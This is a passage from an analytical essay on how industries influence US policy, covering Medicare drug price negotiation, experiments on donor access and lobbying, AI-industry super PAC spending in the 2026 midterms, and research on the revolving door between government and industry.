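Even a Congress friendlier to the industry did not repeal negotiation, and the Trump administration has entrenched it. Kansteiner (2026) reported in *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA* that the agency that runs Medicare codified the program's framework in November 2026. The third round of talks produced 13 prices. According to the agency's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*, these would have cut Medicare's net spending on the drugs by an estimated $9.2 billion, or 45 percent, if they had applied in 2025. Counting the discounts that manufacturers must already give under Part D lowers the estimate to $5.5 billion, or 33 percent.

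In court, the companies have failed to overturn the program but have had some success in disputes over which drugs it covers. The Supreme Court refused to hear appeals from six of them in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drug Companies Spurned by Supreme Court on Price Negotiation Law* (2026). *Merck, AZ lawsuits against Medicare price negotiations swatted down* (Dunleavy, 2026) reported two more defeats in August. But a court order has kept Botox out of the third round for now. An appeals panel also let the drugmaker Teva challenge the rules for deciding which drugs qualify, though the government has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Teva Ruling Creates Medicare Drug 'Chaos,' Full DC Circ. Told*.

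Most favored nation pricing has had a similar history. Trump has pressed Congress to write it into law over PhRMA's strong opposition (Bloomberg Government, *PhRMA Lobbying Remains Near Record High, PBMs Drop*, 2026). By November 2026, industry pushback and delays had stalled drug-price reform in Congress (LaPointe, *Republicans contend with lack of drug policy action, despite controlling Congress*, 2026). But the administration went ahead on its own. Its new rule ties rebates on drugs covered by Medicare Part B, mostly those that doctors administer, to prices in 19 countries (Jeffries, *CMS finalizes new drug pricing model*, 2026), and PhRMA has sued. Meanwhile, individual companies have made their own deals with the White House. Those that sign pricing and domestic manufacturing agreements pay no tariff on their drugs until January 2029, according to KNSI, a Minnesota radio station.

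### What four rounds can and cannot show

The table below compares the four rounds. The lobbying figures come from Wouters for 2009 and from OpenSecrets for 2022 and 2025, with the 2025 figure taken from Truthout's *Drug Companies Boosted Lobbying by 23 Percent Ahead of TrumpRX Launch* (2026). The 2022 and 2025 figures are converted to 2018 dollars with the consumer price index.

| Law | Party in control | Senate votes needed | Industry lobbying, $ million | Medicare negotiation |
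|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Republicans | 60 | no comparable figure | barred |
| 2010 | Democrats | 60 | 318 (in 2009) | still barred |
| 2022 | Democrats | 50 plus vice president | about 320 | enacted |
| 2025 | Republicans | 50 plus vice president | about 355 | narrowed |

After inflation, the drug industry spent almost the same amount when it won in 2010 as when it lost in 2022. Democrats controlled Congress and the White House both times, with a much larger Senate majority in 2010. Neither spending nor party control alone can explain the different results. Following one industry over time can show this because its products, reputation and allies in Congress stay mostly the same, whereas a one-off comparison of two industries could not, because they would differ in all three.

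But too much else changed between 2010 and 2022. The number of Senate votes needed fell, price negotiation became a way to fund the rest of the bill, and the industry had no deal with the sponsors. Public frustration may also have grown, since spending per person on retail prescription drugs roughly doubled between 1999 and 2017 after adjusting for inflation. Any of these changes could have been decisive, and four rounds are too few to separate their effects. The rounds also affected one another. Democrats who regretted the 2010 bargain had a reason not to repeat it, and the 2025 fight was about exemptions from a program created in 2022. Because of the selection problem, similar spending in 2009 and 2022 does not show that the money had no effect in either year.

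State ballot measures suggest that the industry can win even when voters are paying attention. Drug and health-product companies put $661 million into ballot campaigns from 1999 to 2018. Voters in California (2005 and 2016) and Ohio (2017) rejected all three price-cutting measures that the industry opposed. In 2005, Californians also rejected a voluntary discount plan that the industry supported. This fits the wider finding that blocking a change is easier than winning one, although voters might have rejected the measures even without the industry's campaigning.

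### The prediction for AI

If AI follows the same course, its companies may lose a prominent vote to a majority determined to pass a safety law, then regain ground through exemptions, start dates and later amendments. Observers would have to judge how determined the majority is before the vote, for example by whether party leaders have publicly committed to the bill. Otherwise every law that passes will seem to confirm the prediction. The prediction would be wrong if a strict federal AI law survived the next two Congresses intact despite industry efforts to narrow it. A repeal would also count against it, since drugmakers have not come close to winning one.

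An AI safety law would probably be harder to pass than the 2022 drug law. Testing and reporting duties have little effect on the federal budget, so their sponsors could not easily use reconciliation and would need 60 Senate votes. Democrats were in that position in 2010 and had to bargain with the industry to pass anything. The public would also lose more of the law's benefit to delays. Thirteen extra months are a small part of Keytruda's time on the market, but they could cover the whole period in which an AI model is among the most capable.

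## Campaign money: experiments, close elections and the 2026 midterms

Nearly all the members of Congress who received the most drug-industry money had power over drug laws. This shows where the industry thought its money would be useful, but those members might have treated drugmakers just as well without it. The ideal way to test whether money makes a difference would be to choose at random which politicians hear from a donor, and two political scientists did something close to that.

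### Meetings for donors

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 House offices for a meeting with about a dozen of its local members. All 191 representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. Everyone the group planned to bring had given to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described them as donors, while the emails to the other 127 described them as concerned constituents but were otherwise identical.

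| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The offices that knew about the donations were only slightly more likely to grant a meeting, but they sent more senior people. Differences as large as those in the middle two rows would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the numbers are small. Twelve of the 64 groups described as donors met a senior official, compared with 7 of the other 127, and only eight groups in the whole experiment met a member of Congress.

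The email did not say whom the visitors had given to, so the offices were not knowingly repaying a gift. They may have hoped for a future donation, assumed that donors know more or care more about policy, or thought that a group that mentions its donors must be serious about the bill. Kalla and Broockman argue that large donors, who often hand over checks in person, probably get at least as much access as these visitors got from a few words in an email.

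In a later experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how city governments in five states complied with freedom of information requests and found no evidence that donors had greater access. This result is compatible with the earlier one because cities have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas a representative chooses whom to meet and has time for only a few groups.

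Access to a legislator also falls far short of influence over policy. Giving up half an hour for a meeting is much less risky for a legislator than changing a vote, which can lose them their seat. They might even grant the meeting to placate a donor who won't get the vote. Only nine representatives cosponsored the chemical bill during the experiment, at the same rate in both groups, and several of them had never replied to the meeting request. The House never voted on the bill. There were too few cosponsors to show whether the better meetings had any effect.

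### Briefings without money

Another set of experiments tested what lobbyists achieve once they reach legislators. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists offered information but no money. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who lobbied for veterans' causes briefed randomly chosen legislators in a Southern state on four of sixteen veterans' bills, also chosen at random. The veteran met 22 of the 24 assigned legislators in person. They cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had heard about, compared with 16.3 percent when nobody briefed the legislator.

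A staff member of the legislature's own veterans' caucus gave the same briefings to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that information can persuade legislators but that they are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. The evidence for this is weaker than the raw percentages suggest, because the staff member's briefings happened to cover more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, the estimated effect of the staff member's briefings was 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. Stronger evidence that such briefings work comes from an earlier experiment in the same legislature, in which similar briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

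The other three experiments took place in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed fact sheets to about 200 legislators at a time and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. In two of them, legislators who received the fact sheet tweeted slightly less often than those who did not. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, so the experiment could not have detected a difference.

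Given these experiments, a late briefing alone probably changes few legislators' public positions. The experiments provide little evidence about lobbying that begins earlier. The lobbyists made contact when the bills' text was largely final, and Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as help to allies predicts that most of the effect comes before then. The lobbying was also for colleges and veterans, causes that few legislators want to oppose. An AI company explaining why a testing rule is unworkable would have more technical knowledge to offer but would probably meet more suspicion.

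### Why companies give so little

If politicians sold policy for contributions, companies should be willing to pay far more than they do. Kang's energy model explains the low spending by diminishing returns to lobbying. In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argue instead that most campaign contributions do not buy policy, and that much campaign giving is a way of taking part in politics. They reviewed earlier research and found that only one in four studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. In their own analysis, the relationship between money and votes mostly disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between legislators and between districts. Giving rises with income, like spending on most things people enjoy, and has probably fallen as a share of the economy over the past century.

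Kalla and Broockman point out that the selection problem can hide real effects here too, because donors may give most to legislators whose support is in doubt. That weakens the evidence from the three in four studies that found no clear effect, as well as from the one in four that found one.

The participation account also fits individuals better than companies. *The Jeffords Effect*, an economics paper on political donations, cites a 1980 study by Welch showing that most contributions go to incumbents who are likely to win. A donor who only wanted to change election results would give to candidates in close races. Giving to safe incumbents makes more sense as a way to get meetings, and the experiment with the 191 offices suggests that donations can help donors get them.

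### What a narrow win is worth to a donor

Close elections offer a natural experiment because chance largely decides whether a company's donation went to a winner or a loser. In a study they summarize for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used this to examine nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. When a listed company had funded only one of the two candidates in a very close race, they checked how its share price moved after the result. If winners repay their donors, share prices should rise for companies whose candidates barely won and fall for those whose candidates barely lost.

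The average returns of the two groups were almost identical. The result was the same for large and small companies, in races for governor and senator, and in elections before and after 2010, when the Supreme Court lifted limits on corporate election spending. A second test, which used betting markets to track Senate candidates' chances during the campaign, also showed little benefit to donors.

The study rules out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of a company's value. For a company worth $10 billion, that limit is $30 million, while its PAC may give a candidate at most $10,000 for a primary and general election together. A donation could therefore return many times its cost without showing up in these data. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch accept this but note that the gain would still be too small to give any one employee a financial reason to contribute to the company's PAC.

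Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a similar method. In close special elections, which fill seats left vacant between regular elections, companies that had funded the winner outperformed companies that had funded the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their value. Special elections are useful to study because investors learn about one seat at a time, but close ones are rare, so other news about a few companies that week can distort the average. The larger study deserves more weight, especially since an effect of several percent should have appeared in at least one of its subgroups.

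*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* likewise found that major decisions by regulators and courts on donation rules, which affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, had no apparent effect on the share prices of the companies concerned. Investors did not seem to think that losing the right to give would cost the companies much.

### States that lost their spending bans

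These share-price studies, like the comparisons of banks, would miss a benefit that every company shared, such as lower business taxes. Comparing states avoids this problem.

Before 2010, about half the states banned companies from spending their own money on ads for or against candidates. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects such spending if it is independent of the candidate. The ruling ended the state bans, whatever their legislators wanted, and changed nothing in states that had no ban. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) linked the ruling to an increase of about 4 percentage points in Republican candidates' chances of winning state house seats. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) found that states adopted more business-friendly policies after losing their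 bans.

Republicans did very well across the country in 2010 and drew many of the new district maps the following year. If they gained more in the states with bans for unrelated reasons, the ruling would appear to have caused policies that it did not. But if a general move to the right were the whole explanation, policies that matter little to companies should have shifted too, and Gilens and his coauthors found no such shift. Their study is the best evidence here that election spending changes policy, and the change it finds is one whose benefits companies share.

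### Fairshake and the value of a threat

Election spending can also influence politicians whom nobody spends money on. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors, made this its strategy in 2024. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the group builds a very large fund, uses some of it to punish candidates who favor regulation, and gives to friends and potential friends in both parties. Early in 2024, Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who was running for the Senate in California. It later spent about $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Both might have lost anyway, since Porter had stronger rivals and Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points. But the spending could still influence other politicians if they believed it might have made the difference.

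An invented example shows when such a threat works. Suppose that sponsoring a bill to regulate an industry raises a legislator's chance of reelection by 2 percentage points, because voters like the bill, and that a $10 million attack lowers it by 20 points. Sponsoring the bill then hurts the legislator's chances overall if the risk of being attacked is above 10 percent. A group with $50 million can attack five people. If 100 legislators sponsor such bills, each faces a 5 percent risk, and sponsoring is still worthwhile. If only 20 do, the risk is 25 percent, and each would do better not to sponsor one. The group can therefore deter almost everyone or almost no one, depending on how many colleagues legislators expect to sponsor such bills. The threat is also weaker if someone else pays to defend the targets, or if the attack makes them famous.

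When a threat to spend money against legislators works perfectly, the money is never spent, so spending records cannot reveal the threat. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who study only the money spent to police who count only the robberies in which someone fires a gun. Comparing legislators' behavior before and after the fund appears would give better evidence. If the threat deters them, legislators who once backed regulation should say less about it, and the drop should be larger among those who expect a hard primary than among those who are retiring. The drop should also be limited to the industry's issue.

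Nobody seems to have done such a study for crypto. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website says Fairshake put $200 million into the 2024 elections and presents a major bill as the result. Sledge puts the spending only in the tens of millions. Congress did treat crypto more favorably in 2025, but Trump had campaigned as a supporter of the industry and Republicans had won both chambers, so the law might have changed without Fairshake.

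### Two AI networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, followed this model for AI. It supports light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from an OpenAI executive and from investors in the company, though it is often described as OpenAI's own.

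Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not go to elections. However, a donation for public education can free up money from a group's other donors for campaigning.

Crypto companies had faced no rival of similar size in 2024, but the AI industry faced one immediately. By late June 2026, groups that wanted more regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups that wanted less had spent $22 million, according to figures from the newsletter Transformer that Rogelberg (2026) cites in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*,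 that Leading the Future's fundraising had prompted the decision to donate to the safety side, because politicians might otherwise be afraid to speak. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

In the early primaries, Leading the Future mostly supported Republicans in reliably Republican districts and Democrats in reliably Democratic ones. Its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober in Texas, nearly half of all advertising for Gober in that primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober and two other Texans the group helped won their nominations. The ads in such races seldom mentioned AI, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think of it. In Illinois, the AI and crypto industries spent millions in Democratic primaries and often lost, Fortune (2026) reported. Public First spent $1.6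 million supporting Rep. Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, who led by little more than 1,000 votes on election night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In a race that close, even a small effect on votes could have decided the outcome.

### The Bores primary

The two networks spent against each other in New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had coauthored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to oppose him. Three other AI-focused groups together spent nearly $19 million to support him, most of it from Public First, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Sledge's total for the race is lower, at $21.3 million, because it counts only the two main networks.

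Bores finished second in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, took 39 percent of the vote, helped by a $10 million contribution from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. But Lasher had also cosponsored the RAISE Act, and supports a moratorium on building data centers. On election night, Lasher told both AI camps that neither would influence Lasher's votes in office. The industry's network had defeated its target, but the winner was another supporter of AI regulation. Public First and its allies lost despite outspending the network by more than two to one.

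The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and ended within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supports AI regulation, which gives him a reason to read the race this way. Candidates often rise in the polls as a campaign goes on, and $19 million of friendly advertising would help almost any candidate. It is hard to separate the effect of the backlash from the effect of the money it attracted.

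### South Carolina, safe seats and data centers

After New York, the industry's network became more cautious. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described the network's reserve as a sign that the biggest spending might lie ahead. But by October 26 Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Sledge found that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

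The large exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. The $4.8 million is more than 5 percent of the AI super PACs' total spending by late October. Either much of it was spent in the last days, or the race ratings that Sledge used did not count South Carolina as contested. Leading the Future's general-election spending totaled about $10 million, so nearly half may have gone to this one losing race and most of the rest to safe seats.

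Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping them. On the same day, voters sided against AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These results are strong evidence of how voters feel about data centers, which they can see and blame for higher electricity bills and water use, but weaker evidence of how they feel about safety testing for AI models, which was not on the ballot. Data centers did not decide every race, though. In Utah's June primary, Rep. Blake Moore declined to oppose a huge proposed data center and still beat a Republican challenger who had made it a central issue.

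Polls show the same gap between disliking AI and voting on it. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 percent of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI came 29th in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue. AI as a whole was therefore still fairly low in salience, in Culpepper's sense, in mid-2026, though data centers were much higher. Companies could lose a public fight over where to build data centers and still have plenty of room to influence the details of a testing rule.

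### Why the published totals differ

Reports of how much the AI industry spent on the midterms range from under $50 million to $185 million. The highest figure comes from *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post by the maker of a voter guide, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives one almost as high. Both figures count what donors contributed. The lower figures count what groups spent, and they cover different groups and periods.

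| Total | Whose money | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $185 million | AI companies and investors | money put into political committees | *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* |
| Over $140 million | Leading the Future and affiliates | money raised by April 2026, by their own account | Axios |
| $79 million | all AI super PACs | spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
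| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | spending in primaries | Sledge |
| $48 million | safety groups and individual donors | spending on candidates by mid-October | Curi |

The $79 million from the writer Molly White's tracker is the best single figure for what AI super PACs spent to influence congressional elections. About $61 million of it is the two networks' $50.7 million in primaries plus Leading the Future's roughly $10 million in the general election. Public First's general-election spending and smaller groups probably make up the rest. Adding the $48 million would presumably count the safety groups' super PACs twice, though that figure also includes individuals' direct gifts to candidates, which a count of super PACs leaves out.

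Money raised is a poor guide to money spent on elections. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, and a network's affiliates can also spend on staff, polling and general advertising. It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes it difficult to see where the money ended up. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

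By any of these counts, the AI money was a small part of outside spending. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) reports that outside groups spent $3.69 billion on the 2026 House and Senate races, so the AI super PACs accounted for about 2 percent. A few million dollars from one industry is small next to the parties' own spending in a contested Senate race but can dominate a House primary, which is one reason a group with a narrow interest would spend there.

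### Why win rates prove little

By July 2026, 25 of the 26 candidates that Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won, as had everyone Public First's group supported except Bores, according to the article on Rep. Lieu's website. The two networks have opposite aims, but both could win more than 90 percent of the time because they mostly chose different races and backed favorites. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI groups usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

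Suppose one group spends on 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, and its ads have no effect. On average, 19 of them will win. Another group spends on 20 candidates in even races and raises each one's chance to 60 percent, which would be a remarkably large effect. On average, 12 of them will win, two more than without the spending. The first group can advertise a 95 percent success rate even though it changed no results, while the second group's rate is only 60 percent.

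Losing can be just as uninformative. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculated the share of each group's general-election spending that went to the winning side. The share was 3 percent of $345 million for the main Republican super PAC in Senate races and 100 percent of $282 million for its Democratic counterpart. Both groups concentrated on close races in a good year for Democrats, and the quality of their ads surely can't account for a gap that large. Fairshake's Republican arm, Defend American Jobs, spent only 22 percent of its $72.5 million on the winning side, probably for the same reason. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races also lost, which is again better evidence about the political year than about AI.

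Even the overall numbers can support either conclusion. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69 percent, but only 44 percent of the money backed winners. Both figures come from the same filings, and they differ because groups on the losing side put enormous sums into a few races.

A fair test would compare each candidate's result with what forecasters expected before the AI money arrived, or with the results of similar candidates who got none. With 68 seats, many of them safe, such a test could detect only a very large effect, so we cannot learn from the general-election results whether the ads moved voters by a point or two.

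### Did the money fail?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." The industry's spending did have little identifiable effect on who sits in Congress. Its largest investment in a contested general election failed, and its most famous success replaced one sponsor of an AI safety law with another.

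But the super PACs may not have been trying mainly to choose members. White told Michigan Public (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026) that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, and that the super PACs were largely sending a message to other candidates. Kovacevich said much the same. If so, the spending should be judged by whether candidates changed what they said or sponsored. The visible cases suggest that many did not. Bores and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind an earlier AI safety bill, both entered House races after Leading the Future launched. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won a state Senate seat.

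These people are poor evidence against deterrence in general, because they were already known for the issue and had the most to lose by abandoning it. Deterrence would show up among legislators with no strong view who quietly decided to work on something else, and nobody has counted them. Still, the invented example suggests why the threat was probably weaker than Fairshake's. Targets could expect a rival network to defend them, the attacks brought publicity, and many candidates were willing to criticize the industry at the same time. Leading the Future's retreat from contested races also suggests a weaker threat, since candidates have less reason to fear a group that has stopped attacking people.

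Spending on safe seats may have helped the industry more than its critics assume, because new members know who paid for the ads. Leading the Future supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, and argues that AI legislation will need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore support from both parties. Many of its candidates will serve for years. If they treat the network's donors the way House offices treated CREDO's donors in Kalla and Broockman's experiment, the industry will get meetings with senior people when Congress writes AI bills.

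### Testing this in the next Congress

The research suggests that AI campaign money will increase companies' access to members more than it changes votes. Members with help from either network should meet its allies more often, and at a more senior level, than similar members without it. The two groups should differ little in their final votes once researchers account for party and for what each member said about AI before the money arrived. The prediction would be wrong if members with industry support turned against safety rules they had favored, while similar members without it did not. Few members publish their calendars, so the part about votes will be easier to test than the part about meetings.

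Deterrence should also be weak as long as data centers stay unpopular and safety groups can match the industry's spending. If legislators facing a difficult primary stopped sponsoring binding AI rules while retiring colleagues with similar records continued, that would suggest that deterrence is stronger than expected. Supporters of regulation would have the most reason to worry if this happened in a year when Leading the Future spent almost nothing, because the group would be getting its way without attacking anyone.

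## People who move between government and industry

A company that wants access to officials can also hire a former official, as Anthropic did with at least three of its lobbyists. LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* (2026) counts 866 members of Congress and congressional staff who became lobbyists in 2025. That is 60 percent more than in 2024 and above the previous record of 777, set in 2007. Part of the rise is routine, because more people leave jobs in Congress in the year after a presidential election.

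The revolving door could affect policy in several ways, and each would leave different traces in data:

- **Connections.** Former officials may sell access to people they know. Their income should then fall when those people lose power, even though the lobbyist knows as much about policy as before.
- **Leniency.** Officials may go easy on companies because they hope for a job. They should then treat likely employers better than they treat everyone else, especially when those employers are hiring.
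- **Expertise.** Companies may want people who understand the rules, and agencies may want people who understand the industry. Officials who later leave should then be at least as strict as their colleagues, because strictness shows skill, and companies should hire more of them when regulators are active.

The same person can do all of these things, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

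### What a connection is worth

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen's *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting. *“Revolving door” lobbyists* (2010), the economists' column based on an earlier version of the paper, put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice. Lobbyists lost more when their former boss was a senator rather than a House member, or held a senior position.

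Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about a quarter of their revenue when the senator left office. Their knowledge of subjects like tax law didn't change, so clients must have been paying for something else with that share. The drop can't be explained by less able staff working for politicians in decline, because their revenue would have shrunk gradually. Still, some of what the lobbyists lost may have been a kind of expertise, such as knowing how that senator thinks and what voters in the state want, and they kept the other three-quarters of their revenue.

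Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, asked whether lobbyists follow politicians or issues. They studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008 and counted a lobbyist as connected to any legislator whose campaign they had given to. When legislators moved to new committees, connected lobbyists tended to take up the same new issues. For example, a health-care lobbyist might start working on defense after a legislator they knew joined a defense committee. Connected pairs shared 17 to 77 percent more new issues than other pairs, depending on the controls used. The average pair shared only 0.16 new issues, so even the largest estimate adds about an eighth of an issue per pair.

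Lobbyists followed only politicians of their own party, and nonspecialists did so most. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26 percent of specialists belonged to the other party, compared with about 17 percent of nonspecialists. This suggests that politicians want information, since they can learn more from people with opposite biases, while a trade in favors would give them no reason to prefer specialists from the other party. But these specialists made up less than 8 percent of a politician's connected lobbyists, and clients paid for connections more consistently than for expertise.

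Bertrand and colleagues measured connections by donations, so their study is better evidence about connections in general than about the revolving door. When they instead defined a connection as a lobbyist having once worked for a politician, connected pairs did not overlap in issues significantly more than other pairs. They suggest that some of these old ties may have weakened.

Clients who pay for connections may not get better policy. McKay and Lazarus (2023), in *Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying*, tested this with earmarks, sums that Congress directs to a named recipient. They followed more than 5,000 US colleges and universities for 12 years. In years when a school lobbied, it could expect 54 percent more earmarks and 24 percent more earmarked money, which suggests that many of the extra earmarks were small. Hiring former members of Congress or their staff had an additional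 effect, mostly among schools that spent little on lobbying. But a school might start lobbying because its representative has just joined the committee that hands out the money, so lobbying may not explain all of the gain. The finding also may not carry over to safety regulation, because a weaker safety rule usually has opponents, while an earmark for a college harms nobody in particular.

Lobbying disclosures also miss some of these moves, so counts like LegiStorm's give a minimum. *Shadow Lobbyists* (D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) found that a lobbying firm's revenue rises by 10 to 20 percent when a former congressional official joins without registering as a lobbyist.

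### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. The office assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners cannot pick the easy ones from a firm they like. Supervisors are too busy to check most decisions closely.

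Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a future employer. The average grant rate was 63 percent. The lower figure compares an examiner's decisions on the future employer with the same examiner's decisions on other firms, and adjusts for how often each firm usually succeeds. It therefore cannot be explained by generally lenient examiners or unusually good firms.

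Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents than others did. This suggests that the examiners were not simply drawn to work at firms whose applications were strong. Examiners were also more lenient, by about 5 points in the strictest comparison, toward firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left the patent office favored firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to find work, while those who stayed did not.

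This is hard to explain unless examiners wanted to please potential employers, though they need not have made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann think tacit understandings are more likely than explicit ones. They also warn against concluding that examiners should be barred from such jobs. A ban could deter talented people from joining the office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

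### Lawyers who were tougher before they left

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tracked 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. Before leaving, this group won higher damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, and they were no softer in other ways.

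SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been the toughest enforcers. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this work, rather than the median, was associated with 28 percent higher damages in the lawyer's earlier SEC cases. It was also associated with a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charging the company's chief executive, which can make an enemy of an influential person. Lawyers would have the most reason to do favors for these firms, so the result counts against the idea that they go easy in hope of a job. The pattern appeared only among lawyers who joined SEC specialists. Able lawyers may win more and get better offers, but that would not explain why the pattern was limited to this group.

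Some outcomes were weaker, however, among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, if they were based in Washington or the firm had many former SEC staff. DeHaan and colleagues could also see only cases that the SEC had filed. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could do much more by persuading the agency to drop an investigation, and the SEC does not publish those decisions. They ran a useful but indirect test on cases that attracted heavy press coverage, where the agency would find it harder to drop charges, and found no sign that lawyers made up for this with softer treatment later.

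The study also looked at lawyers who moved the other way, from private law firms to the SEC. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings, they got much the same results as the other lawyers.

### Bank regulators and health appointees

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the careers of 34,064 current and former bank regulators from a professional networking website. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was harsh, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they traded leniency for jobs. More people also joined the regulatory agencies at those times. Lucca and colleagues prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling," in which people join an agency to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. This would give regulators a reason to favor complex rules rather than leniency.

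The averages could still hide favors to particular banks, as Lucca and colleagues acknowledge. Banks in trouble with regulators also need more people who understand the rules, so they would hire such people even if some regulators had been lenient. The study is more convincing on how hard it is to keep staff. Among people who became bank regulators in 1988, 88 percent stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Regulators with more education left sooner, and more left during economic booms. People may leave a short job from the 1980s off an online résumé, though, which would exaggerate the change.

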